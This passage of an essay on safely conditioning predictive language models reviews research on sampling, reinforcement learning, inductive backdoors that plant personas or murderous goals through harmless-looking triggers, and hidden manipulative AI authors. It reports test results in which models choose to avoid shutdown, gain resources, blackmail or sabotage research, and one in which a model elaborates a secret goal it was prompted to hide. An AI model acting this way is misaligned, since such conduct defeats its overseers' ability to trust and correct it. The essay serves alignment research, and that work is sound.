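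A model can also outperform its training data without being asked for a high score. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next character in records of online chess games, drawn from a database of about a billion games. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

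The difference came from temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable next token. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move as often as the players in its data would, and near zero it nearly always plays the most probable one. Near zero, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 scores about 95% of the available points against one rated 1000.

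Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Weak players often find a good move, and they blunder in different ways, so the most frequent move in a position is often better than any single player's choice. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model that exactly reproduces the mixture of its experts can't beat the best of them, but that lowering the temperature can be enough to beat that expert. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where a blunder would have done a lot of damage.

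Here the better moves were the more probable ones, which qualifies the claim that better output has to come from a less likely condition. Tan and colleagues similarly found that, among individual answers, quality and probability rose together slightly.

However, the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500 at any temperature. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think the reason is that its training games were less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. They add that removing errors is not evidence of new solutions that human experts couldn't devise. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways a model can outperform its sources, by drawing on the right specialist for each question or by combining the knowledge of several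 specialists. Its framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

A user who wants better research could benefit from all of this without assuming anything less likely. But a vote only removes mistakes that people make independently. If nearly everyone in a young field shares a wrong assumption, the most probable text contains it too.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reward the correct ones. In the ideal case described by Korbak and colleagues, this training only conditions the original, or base, model on a high score. Since 2025 researchers have argued over whether it does more than that in practice.

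The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. It also shows roughly how improbable a correct solution is. If a model succeeds about once in 256 attempts, success has about 8 bits of improbability.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that others had trained by reinforcement learning. For programming and images, the starting models had already learned to follow instructions. With one attempt per problem, the trained versions were clearly better. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then solved more problems. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

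With so many attempts, a model might reach a correct answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems that each model solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They conclude that the training made existing solutions more frequent but made some rare ones disappear. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's outputs extended what it could solve.

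If training mainly selects among texts the base model can already produce, better sampling might have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raised the base model's probability for each whole text to the fourth power, which makes probable texts far more dominant. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single continuation with an overall probability of 40%, and another leads to two continuations with 30% each. Sharpening the whole texts gives the first opening a 61% chance, while sharpening only the choice of opening gives the second an 84% chance, even though each of its continuations is less probable. A wrong turn in reasoning can be like the second opening, likely in itself but with no continuation that is very likely.

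Nobody can list every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution. Their method repeatedly rewrites a draft from a random point onwards and accepts or rejects the new version according to how probable it is. Without any training or answer checker, it nearly matched reinforcement learning on a standard set of mathematics problems and did better on some programming and general tasks. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler for the same distribution that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

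In Korbak and colleagues' formula, this is conditioning with the model's own log-probability as the score, since p⁴ = p × exp(3 log p). The user assumes nothing about the world and only prefers typical text. If that were generally enough to match reinforcement learning, much of the gain from reinforcement learning would be available without any improbable assumption.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the method of Karan and Du on harder problems. They used a model with 4 billion parameters and 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with up to 8,192 tokens per answer. The method gave no consistent improvement over choosing the most probable token each time, partly because of long answers. The share of answers with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

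In one test, the base model wrote the text, but the trained model's preferred token was used wherever the two models preferred different ones, which was at about 4% of positions. In another test, the base model wrote its whole answer except the first word, which was set to "Alright", the word the trained model always began with.

| Method | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
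| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Whole-text sharpening at selected positions | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| Base model starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Trained model's token at about 4% of positions | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Conditioning on the opening word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain in one-attempt accuracy. Texts that begin this way presumably tend to come from someone working patiently through a problem. The rest of the gain depended on later choices that sharpening didn't reproduce. The mixed method also kept more variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. However, it requires running both models at every step.

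Other researchers have used staged training to get past the limits of the base model. *h1* (2025) reports training a model on progressively longer chains of short problems. On chains longer than any in training, the trained model still beat the starting model when each had 128 attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes staged training that led a model to solve a family of puzzles completely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@256 across three model families, but a teacher helped with problems at the edge of each model's ability, so the result is close to the earlier finding that a stronger model's outputs can teach something new.

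Staged training can go further than selection from a fixed model because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. If each stage makes common the outputs that the previous model produced once in 1,000 attempts, then after three stages the model regularly produces outputs that the original would have produced once in a billion attempts (about 30 bits of selection). Those outputs are too rare to find by sampling from the original. But the model is then three stages removed from the human text it first learned to predict, and the safety argument for predictors relies on the model's connection to that text.

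The dispute has narrowed but isn't settled. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the outcome depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites evidence that models learn to combine skills they gained in pre-training, but it remains unclear how far they acquire entirely new ones. The basic pattern still appears in newer models. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised the one-attempt accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. All these experiments use fairly small open models and modest amounts of training, so they don't establish the limits of the much larger systems that leading companies train.

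### Rare tasks and altered rules

The second group of experiments tests whether a model still does what the prompt describes when the prompt is unusual. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the task, the input or the correct output is common in text, even if the task has a single right answer and frequency shouldn't matter. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found the effects they expected. For example, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable one, even though the decoding rule was the same.

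In 2024 the same researchers repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did far better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letters of words instead of the first. It still made more mistakes in the improbable cases and used more reasoning tokens on them. Extra reasoning can therefore make up for much of the disadvantage of an unusual request.

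In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks, asking models to add numbers in base 9, write programs in a version of Python that counts from one, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. They also asked simpler questions to check that the models understood the new rules. The models usually did better than chance under the altered rules, but consistently worse than under the normal ones. In arithmetic, they did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11.

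A sum in base 9 is unfamiliar, but it assumes nothing improbable about the world. A model that slips back into base 10 does so out of habit, not because it has inferred another explanation for the prompt, and better models should make fewer such mistakes. The models tested are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The direction of the effect is the finding most likely to last, since o1 still showed it despite large improvements.

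### Models that act as if in another era

A model may also apply a condition more broadly than the user intended. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names. Afterwards it behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. When asked about major recent inventions, for instance, it mentioned the electrical telegraph.

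The training data never gave a date. The model's behaviour fits the backward step in Bayesian prediction, which infers who is likely to have written a text. The simplest explanation for the old bird names is a writer from that time, although a historian of bird-watching could also use them and would know about computers. Developers who wanted only the old names also got other behaviour from the period.

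Another experiment, closer to the worry about dangerous authors, used 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless, and none identified him by itself. A model trained on all of them took on his persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects. Few people fit a long list of traits, even when each trait is common. If half of all people shared each of twenty independent traits, only about one person in a million would have all twenty. A user who keeps adding harmless details to a condition may likewise describe an author they would not have chosen.

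In a third experiment, they further trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. Giving the year as 1984, when the first film came out, was enough to make the model predict that film's robot instead and adopt its murderous goals, which were not in the further training data.

It may be hard to keep such effects within bounds. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines how training on one subject changes a model's character on others. For each pair of subjects, the relationship between the two changes was nearly the same across model families, sizes and training settings. When developers adjusted the whole model, they generally couldn't reduce the spread by changing the training settings without also weakening the intended behaviour. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows that earlier training also matters. After one round of training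 under the default prompt, a second round under a different prompt improved behaviour under other prompts equally. Both papers study personas, not historical periods, but developers who impose conditions by training would face the same difficulty.

These results show that a model can infer far more from a condition than the condition contains, and can infer a malign author even when no single part of the condition is malign. However, none of these models had to choose between an honest history and a staged one.

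### The tests proposed in 2023

Hubinger and colleagues ended their paper with a list of proposed experiments. One would observe how a model's predictions change as researchers tell it increasingly unlikely things: first that "GPU production has gone down significantly", then that all AI systems have spontaneously melted, and finally that "it is currently ancient Greece". The aim was to learn how conditions intended to rule out AI authors affect the quality of the work.

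The experiments on eras and altered rules each cover part of this. Betley and colleagues made a model act as if it were in another century, but they did this through training, in a single step, and didn't measure how well it did research in that setting. Wu and colleagues could compare more and less common rules, but the rules weren't about the state of the world. Neither experiment tested a series of increasingly improbable conditions while tracking both the quality of the output and the world it came from, and those are the results a user of the method most needs.

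Another proposal was to give a model part of an electromagnetism textbook, changed so that space has seven dimensions. The model might continue with correct seven-dimensional physics, repeat the original textbook as if the change were a misprint, or write science fiction. *Reasoning or Reciting?* uses a very similar design, altering one rule where the right answer is known. It shows that models partly follow the change and partly fall back on the original. It didn't test whether models treat the text as fiction, which matters more for conditions about the future.

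Hubinger and colleagues had begun to examine that question by testing whether models took articles with future dates for real ones. The models missed some obvious clues. One judged an article about snow in New York authentic even though it was dated July. This is a problem for any plan that relies on supporting details to make a condition convincing. It also means that weak models may miss implausibility that a strong model would detect.

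They also asked whether the base model, given the right prompt for each behavior, could do everything a model can do after training on human feedback. The "Alright" experiment tests a version of this question for training on checkable answers. Opening with that one word recovered about a third of the gain from training, and a longer opening ("Alright, I") added nothing. A better prompt might recover more, but the later choices contributed more than the opening did.

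### Whether gains or faithfulness fail first

The experiments differ in whether the gains or the faithfulness failed first. In chess, the gains stopped first. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 still played like them, but there were no more random mistakes to remove. In the gambling task, faithfulness failed first, and the gains disappeared as a result. The agent was supposed to act in a world with ordinary odds, but it copied attempts from a world where the gamble had succeeded. Altered arithmetic is a milder example of the same failure, because an answer in the wrong base is both unfaithful and useless.

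No fixed number of bits separates the successes from the failures. Asking for success worked almost perfectly in the grid world, at 5 bits, but asking for a return above 0.99 did harm in Russo's example, at 4 bits. The two cases differ in what else could produce the requested result. Random actions rarely get the agent to the door with the key, while a volatile option often returns nearly 1 even if it is a poor choice. This agrees with the formula for faithfulness, in which the probability of rival explanations matters as much as that of the intended world.

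A striking research result may come from skill, but it may also come from a lucky guess, an unnoticed error, or a writer who exaggerates. If a user conditions on a report of success, these other explanations become more likely as the claimed success becomes more impressive. So in most requests for outstanding research, faithfulness will probably fail before the gains do, even if no manipulator exists. Requests for answers that a program can check are a partial exception, since the user can discard the failures and lose only the wasted attempts.

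The experiments also cover only the lower end of the scale. The comparisons of base and trained models reach about 10 bits, and they measure how often a model writes a correct solution, not how likely the world is to contain one. In the earlier examples, a month of a researcher's best days came to about 13 bits, and the two-thousand-year research programme to more than 35. Testing conditions that unlikely would require knowing their true consequences, and nobody knows the consequences of histories that never happened.

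## The upper limit where the likeliest author is an AI

The risk calculated so far comes from a hidden AI that stages whatever the user asked for. A predictor can also attribute work to an AI simply because the work is better than people could produce. Such an AI only has to be good at the task, and doesn't need to be hidden or hostile or know anything about the user. The usable range therefore has an upper limit that depends on human ability, even when the baseline probability is very low.

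### Superb chess in 1990 and 2022

In the chess example from Hubinger and colleagues, the likeliest explanation of a superb game changed from people to a computer. The odds that a computer played such a game are the ratio of computer games to human games, multiplied by the ratio of the chances that each kind of game is this good. Invented figures show how the answer could change:

| Year | Share of games by computers | Computer games this good | Human games this good | Odds of a computer |
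|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 2022 | 10% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 560 to 1 |

Hubinger and colleagues expect the same two changes in writing. They think AI systems will write a larger share of all text and that more of what they write will be excellent. The second change matters more in the game example. If computers had played only one game in a thousand in 2022, the odds would still favour a computer by five to one. As a user asks for better games, the chance of a human playing that well falls towards zero, and the odds in favour of a computer grow without limit.

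The same thing happens when capable AI systems are rare or don't exist yet. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of one in a billion to anyone building an AI that can do some piece of work in time, and one in a trillion to people doing it themselves. If such an AI would certainly do the work, the author is a thousand times more likely to be an AI than a person. A lower baseline probability of capable AI raises the limit, but as long as it is above zero, an AI is still the more likely author of any work that people couldn't do.

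### The best that people could do

Hubinger and colleagues call the highest level of capability that careful conditioning might safely reach "max human". It covers any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, suggested to be about five years. Without careful conditioning, safety might break down as soon as a user asks for more than a median person would do. The proposal aims to extend safe use to the range between these two levels.

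Proponents of conditioning predictors accept that the method stops working above the max-human level. They hope the first AI systems able to transform society will still be below that level, so that people can safely use them to work out how to align stronger successors. The plan fails if the first such systems are already well above the level, or if a few years of the best human research isn't enough to align their successors.

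Even five years of a perfect team's work may be too much to ask for, because hardly any team gets perfect conditions, and a good predictor will have learned that. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to anyone assembling such a team and leaving it undisturbed. If the baseline probability of a manipulator is one in 1,000, a manipulator is already ten times as likely as the team to be the author. The max-human level is therefore only an upper bound, and a high baseline can force a user to stop well below it.

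### Asking for no more than the model can do

A predictor can't write a better proof than it can work out, whatever author the prompt describes. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise users to stay on what they call the *capability elicitation frontier*, which means asking for the best work the model can do and no better. Asking for more adds risk without improving the output.

Suppose a model can at best match a good doctoral student. A prompt for a solid thesis chapter might have a natural probability of one in ten, and a prompt for a historic breakthrough one in 10,000. The model would produce student-level work for either prompt. But if the baseline is one in 1,000 and a manipulator could stage either, the risk is about 1% for the chapter and 91% for the breakthrough.

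Asking a model for a breakthrough beyond its ability often brings out its best work, but a more modest prompt could bring out the same work at a lower risk. By this reasoning, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" is a bad title to give a model until it can write such a solution.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest finding the frontier by listing conditions from more to less likely, measuring the output quality for each, and stopping when it no longer improves. This carries some risk because a user can discover that a condition is too demanding only by trying it. The last test is therefore always past the frontier, though small steps keep it close. The user must also be able to tell good work from better work, which becomes harder as the model approaches the user's own ability.

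The advice helps less as models improve. A weak model has no dangerous abilities, so any way of drawing out what it can do is safe. For stronger models, careful conditioning may be enough. Once a model's best work is beyond the max-human level, using its full ability means asking for work that only an AI could have done. Hubinger and colleagues know of no safe method for that case, so a cautious user would have to leave some of the model's ability unused.

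### Whom models name as the author

Hubinger and colleagues saw an early sign that language models might predict text as if an AI had written it. They gave text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, the title "The future of AI", and it produced a bland essay about lost jobs and possible misuse, whose last line identified the author as "an AI writer". They inferred that, at least by the end of the essay, the model assigned most of its probability to an AI author.

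This was weak evidence even in 2023, as their own caveats show. OpenAI had trained the model further after pre-training, which might have biased it towards calling itself an AI. When they asked for the author's name at the start of the essay instead of the end, the model answered "Sophia". When asked at the end, it may have recognised its own essay as the kind of thing an AI writes, or it may have learned that articles end with a line naming the author only when an AI wrote them. They also got a different output when they repeated the original test some time later.

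More recent studies have tested attribution directly, but mostly with AI-written texts. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written each of 1,000 texts. The models were right about one time in ten, no better than guessing. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning often linked high quality with these families. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the grounds that OpenAI had not released it yet. A predictor learns what AI systems can do from its training data, so the level at which it begins to expect an AI author may lag behind what current systems can do.

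*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan et al., 2026) compared up to 21 models and found that they tended to claim as their own the texts they considered better. When a model had to pick its own text from a pair, it was nearly always right if a much weaker model had written the other text, and wrong more than half the time if a much stronger one had. How often models preferred their own texts accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often they recognised them, depending on the type of text.

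Both studies suggest that models treat a text's quality as evidence of who wrote it. But the results can't show whether a model would credit an outstanding text to an AI rather than a person, because AI models wrote all the candidate texts. St. Amand and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 reliably distinguished its own writing from human writing, though it could have relied on style alone.

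The upper limit may also depend on the field. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had AI models judge literary style. They chose the AI-written text 49.7% of the time when it had no authorship label, 39.6% when it was correctly labeled as AI-written, and 62.7% when it was wrongly labeled as human-written. These judges apparently expected people to write better than AI. A predictor with the same expectation should take a superb short story as evidence of a human author, even though it takes a superb chess game as evidence of a computer. This is only an inference, since the study measured preferences, not guesses about authorship.

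### How far the limit has moved

By late 2026, AI systems had produced many of the leading new proofs in mathematics, making the field more like chess. Current training data therefore gives a predictor good grounds for attributing a striking proof to an AI, much stronger than data ending in 2022 would have given.

AI systems are also writing more of the text that predictors learn from, sometimes because developers arrange it. In *Alignment Pretraining* (early 2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues released almost 15 million AI-written documents about how AI systems behave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training models on several hundred thousand of them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes training Anthropic's Claude models on AI-written stories and other documents.

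Careful reasoning may also have become a sign of AI authorship. Asking a model to think step by step works partly because it leads the model to predict a good reasoner. Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2023 that predicting a good reasoner would increasingly mean predicting an AI as AI systems came to reason better than people.

These changes can make a condition more probable but less faithful. An ordinary AI system that openly does the work counts towards natural probability, because it isn't a manipulator. Suppose people have one chance in 10,000 of finding a certain proof within a year, and ordinary AI systems have one chance in ten. Including the AI systems raises the natural probability to about one in ten. If the baseline probability of a manipulator is one in 1,000, the risk that the proof comes from one falls from 91% to about 1%. But nearly all the remaining probability goes to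 ordinary AI systems, and only about 0.1% goes to the human researchers the user wanted to predict. The safety of the condition now depends mainly on how the predictor models ordinary AI systems.

### What kind of AI a predictor imagines

Hubinger and colleagues considered a case where a predictor correctly infers that a predictor like itself wrote some research. They saw no guarantee that it would model that author as aligned.

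*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an AI assistant as a character that a language model has learned to portray. The model builds the character from the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. In one of the paper's examples, someone wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips and planning how to hide it.

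Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged an interest in paperclips. They think the model had to supply a secret goal for an AI character and took a familiar one from writing about AI takeover. The example shows that when a condition hints at a deceptive AI, a predictor may take the details from such writing. It doesn't show that the model gives AI characters secret goals by default, because the prompt had already said that there was one.

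Other evidence suggests a more benign default. Marks and colleagues cite research on the internal activity of several models, which found that the assistant character was represented similarly to helpful, professional people. Much the same pattern was present before the models were trained as assistants, when it seemed to represent human characters of that kind. A model's representation of an AI author may therefore draw as much on conscientious consultants as on science fiction.

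### Changing what models read about AI

Tice and colleagues tested how much the imagined AI depends on what the training text says about AI. Their term *alignment prior* means the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour a model draws on when a prompt tells it to act as a particular character. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation and offered two actions. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, was always one that would serve many different goals.

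One set of questions covered the same situations as the added documents, and the other came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices:

| Training text | Situations in the added documents | Textbook situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
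| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Ordinary writing about AI seems to make the imagined assistant worse, since removing most of it reduced misaligned choices. Removing text about AI is different from removing text written by AI. Adding good examples helped far more than removing writing about AI. Adding bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over to the textbook questions.

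Part of the difference remained after further training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models as assistants in the same way and gave them a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model trained on good examples then made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text after this training. The models were small, the test consisted of two-way choices, and training was too expensive to repeat.

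Kutasov and colleagues found a similar influence in larger models. In a test that offered a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think that in situations that safety training doesn't cover, the model falls back on expectations about AI systems that it learned in pre-training. If so, a predictor may also apply the less favourable expectations to an unnamed AI that it infers is the author of a research report.

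They could improve those expectations. Claude's constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. In another test, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of admirable AI systems, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Related experiments found that the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

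OpenAI had less success. Its researchers trained one version of a model about the size of o4-mini on Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, a second on their documents about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. In more varied chat tests, the first two versions mostly did equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. In tests of the models as agents, average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that whether a model is trained on documents about alignment may matter more than whether the AI systems in those documents behave well.

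It is also unclear when in training to add such documents. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only near the end of pre-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added first-person reflections on values to about 10% of training documents. This improved behaviour in dilemmas about AI risk when the reflections were included from the start, but not when they were added only in a late stage.

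A little contrary evidence can override even a well-taught character. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who chose ships according to a fair charter instead of maximising profit. They then trained it on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that put profit first reduced this to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before.

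Someone using the proposal therefore can't assume that a benign default will hold under every condition. A few details in a prompt that fit a ruthless AI might outweigh many reassuring documents. The comparison is loose because Baines and colleagues changed the model by training it, not by prompting it.

These studies are somewhat encouraging for proponents. The danger from an AI author is the probability that the predictor infers one, multiplied by the probability that that AI would mislead its readers. Even if the first probability is close to one, developers may be able to reduce the second with a little extra text. If they could make it small enough, the max-human level would no longer be the upper limit of the usable range.

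Skeptics can point out that even the best results leave much misbehaviour. A 9% chance of deception would be far too high for research that readers can't check. The 9% figure doesn't estimate that chance, because the questions were designed to make misaligned choices attractive, but nobody has a better figure. The tests also concern how an AI assistant would behave, while a predictor asked for work beyond human ability would have to predict what a much more powerful AI would write. Marks and colleagues note that many fictional AI systems, such as HAL 9000, are bad role models, and a predictor may rely on such characters more heavily when it has to imagine an AI unlike any that exists.

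## Proposals for gaining more while keeping the condition likely

One way to loosen the limits on conditioning is to improve the AI systems in the predicted world. Other proposals are meant to keep dangerous systems out of that world by raising the natural probability of the condition, lowering the baseline probability of a manipulator, or asking for less in each request. Most come from Hubinger, Jermyn and Lucassen, who usually raised the main objections too.

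### One question asked in two ways

Suppose a user wants to know how people can tell when an AI system is deceiving them. All probabilities in this example are invented. The predictor assigns a baseline probability of one in 1,000 that a manipulator exists and a 2% chance per year that one appears later. Any manipulator would stage whatever the user assumed.

An abrupt request gives the predictor a news report, dated next week, that a team has published a complete and independently confirmed method, and the predictor has to write the paper. A mild request starts with the opening of a survey article, dated one year from now, in which a large funder has made the question a priority. The predictor then has to write what researchers learned that year.

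| | Abrupt request | Mild request |
|---|---|---|
| Natural probability | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Odds that a manipulator already exists | 100 to 1 | 1 to 200 |
| Chance that a new one appears in time | below 0.1% | 2% |
| Total risk | 99% | 2.5% |
| Content of an honest output | a complete method | a year's progress |

Even if the complete method were worth a hundred times as much as a year's progress, the two requests would have about the same average value before counting the harm from hostile outputs, which the abrupt request produces 99% of the time.

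### Delaying AI in the predicted world

Most of the risk in the mild request comes from AI systems that don't exist yet, so the simplest precaution is to predict a shorter period. Predicting three months instead of a year would lower the total risk from 2.5% to about 1%. The user would then have to accept three months of progress, because asking for a year's worth in that time would make the condition less likely.

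The user can instead assume an event that slows AI down, even one they don't want to happen. Jermyn's example is a ban on exporting designs for AI chips from the United States, where companies design most such chips but have them made abroad. He thought the predictor would rate this as fairly plausible, given the country's history of protectionism, and that it would delay chip makers by a few years while they built new factories. Hubinger and colleagues add a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a steep rise in the price of computing, a catastrophic solar flare and an "AI winter", in which interest and funding collapse.

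Such an event lowers the chance that a new manipulator appears, but the less likely the event is, the more likely it is that an existing manipulator staged it. Suppose the user wants five years of research. At 2% a year, the risk of a new manipulator is about 10%. An export ban with a natural probability of one in 20 might cut the yearly chance to 0.2%, which lowers the five-year risk to 1%. The risk that a manipulator already exists and staged the ban rises from 0.1% to 2%, so the total is about 3%. If the ban had a natural probability of only one in 200, the total would be over 17%, which is worse than assuming no ban. Assuming the ban reduces the total risk only if its natural probability is above about one in 100.

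Conditioning on a chip shortage has a second drawback when the research is about AI. People in that world can't run many experiments on advanced systems, so their work may be more theoretical than the user would like.

Jermyn also proposed a more ambitious plan, in which the user first delays AI, then steers civilisation towards not wanting it, and then asks for thousands of years of research. For the second step, he imagined a religion that finds dignity only in human work. He insisted that the delay come first because a religion takes decades to spread. Without the delay, a manipulative AI could emerge in that time and would be a good explanation for such a strange social change.

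The order does not protect against a manipulator that exists from the start, because it could stage both steps. If the ban has a probability of one in 20 and the religion one in 1,000, their combined probability is one in 20,000. If the baseline probability of a manipulator is one in 1,000, a manipulator is 20 times as likely as an honest history. Keeping the risk near 1% would require a baseline of about one in two million. Jermyn suggested starting with very mild conditions and exploring a month at a time to find a likely path. That should help the user avoid needlessly strange histories, but the probabilities of small steps also multiply, so ten choices with a probability of one half each have a combined probability of about one in 1,000.

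A commenter doubted the plan would be ready in time, since somebody would probably build a dangerous AI before anyone had a predictor that could cover a thousand years. Jermyn agreed that this could happen. He was hopeful because predictors were then well ahead of other kinds of AI, and because predicting twice as long a period should take at most twice as much computing.

### Broad conditions and hindsight

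*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* recommends the broadest condition that is enough for the user's purpose. Jermyn and Lucassen's exchange about randomised conditions ended with the same advice. Thinking through a specific mechanism helps the user estimate how likely a plan is, but writing the mechanism into the condition excludes every other way the same thing could happen. For example, a fire at a particular factory next March might have a probability of one in 5,000, and a chip shortage from any cause one in 20. Realistic formatting and date labels can help the predictor take a document for genuine, but they don't make the event it describes more likely.

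The user has less control because the predictor determines the cause of the shortage. The most likely cause might be a war that also scatters the researchers. The user can exclude wars, but each exclusion makes the condition less likely again.

Hindsight can show which modest changes would have made a large difference. Lucassen and Hubinger imagine users who train a predictor on data that end five years ago. The users now know that one research programme failed, that another would have worked, and that people chose between them for more or less accidental reasons. The choice could easily have gone the other way, so the condition that it did has a probability of perhaps a quarter to a half (one or two bits), and it may yield five years of good work. But the users must already know which programme was the right one, so they save only the time needed to carry it out. The condition is also less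 likely than it seems if nobody could have had the idea without hindsight.

### Many runs side by side

If a problem splits into parts, the user can give each part to a separate run with its own condition. This keeps each condition's natural probability high, but it limits the depth of the work because no run can build on another's results.

Feeding one run's output into the next would recover some depth, but each round makes the condition less likely, because more research has to have appeared overnight. Hubinger and colleagues think this rules out most forms of factored cognition, in which many small runs pass questions and answers to one another. Training the model on the combined results doesn't help either, because it fills the training data with AI-written text. A person can still read an answer and use it to decide what to ask next, as long as the new condition doesn't include the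 answer itself.

The risk of manipulation also limits the number of runs. If each run has an independent chance p of containing a manipulator, the first one appears after 1/p runs on average. For the mild request, p is 2.5%, so the average is 40 runs. Doing 40 runs would still be unsafe, because the chance that at least one of them contains a manipulator is 64%. A user who will accept a total risk of 5% can do only two runs.

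Correlation between runs relaxes this limit. As explained earlier, a thousand runs are no riskier than one if the predictor is certain whether a manipulator exists and only the user is unsure. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest making the conditions similar, so that the runs tend to be safe or unsafe together. This should help most with a manipulator that already exists, which the predictor might have detected from its data. It probably helps less with one that somebody might build next year, because the predictor is uncertain about that too. Most of the risk in the mild request comes from manipulators that might be built later.

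They also consider comparing several similar runs and taking the majority answer. If three independent runs each have a 2.5% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least two are hostile is about 0.2%. But this assumes that a single hostile output does no harm, and they worry that one might include an attempt to hack the computers running the model. Voting is also hard when the outputs are research papers, since no two runs would write the same one.

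### Asking what to ask

A user can ask for research on how to condition predictors instead of a solution to alignment. Hubinger and colleagues expect people to make progress on this more easily than on alignment as a whole, so a paper about it has a higher natural probability and it is more believable that a human wrote it. Jermyn's "Ask" request for researchers' regrets five years on was a version of the same idea.

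The proposal is somewhat circular, because the user can trust the answer only if they already have a safe enough condition. Hubinger and colleagues accept this but think the question is still a better starting point than a request for the full solution. They add that working on the problem now makes a predictor more likely to predict that people will succeed.

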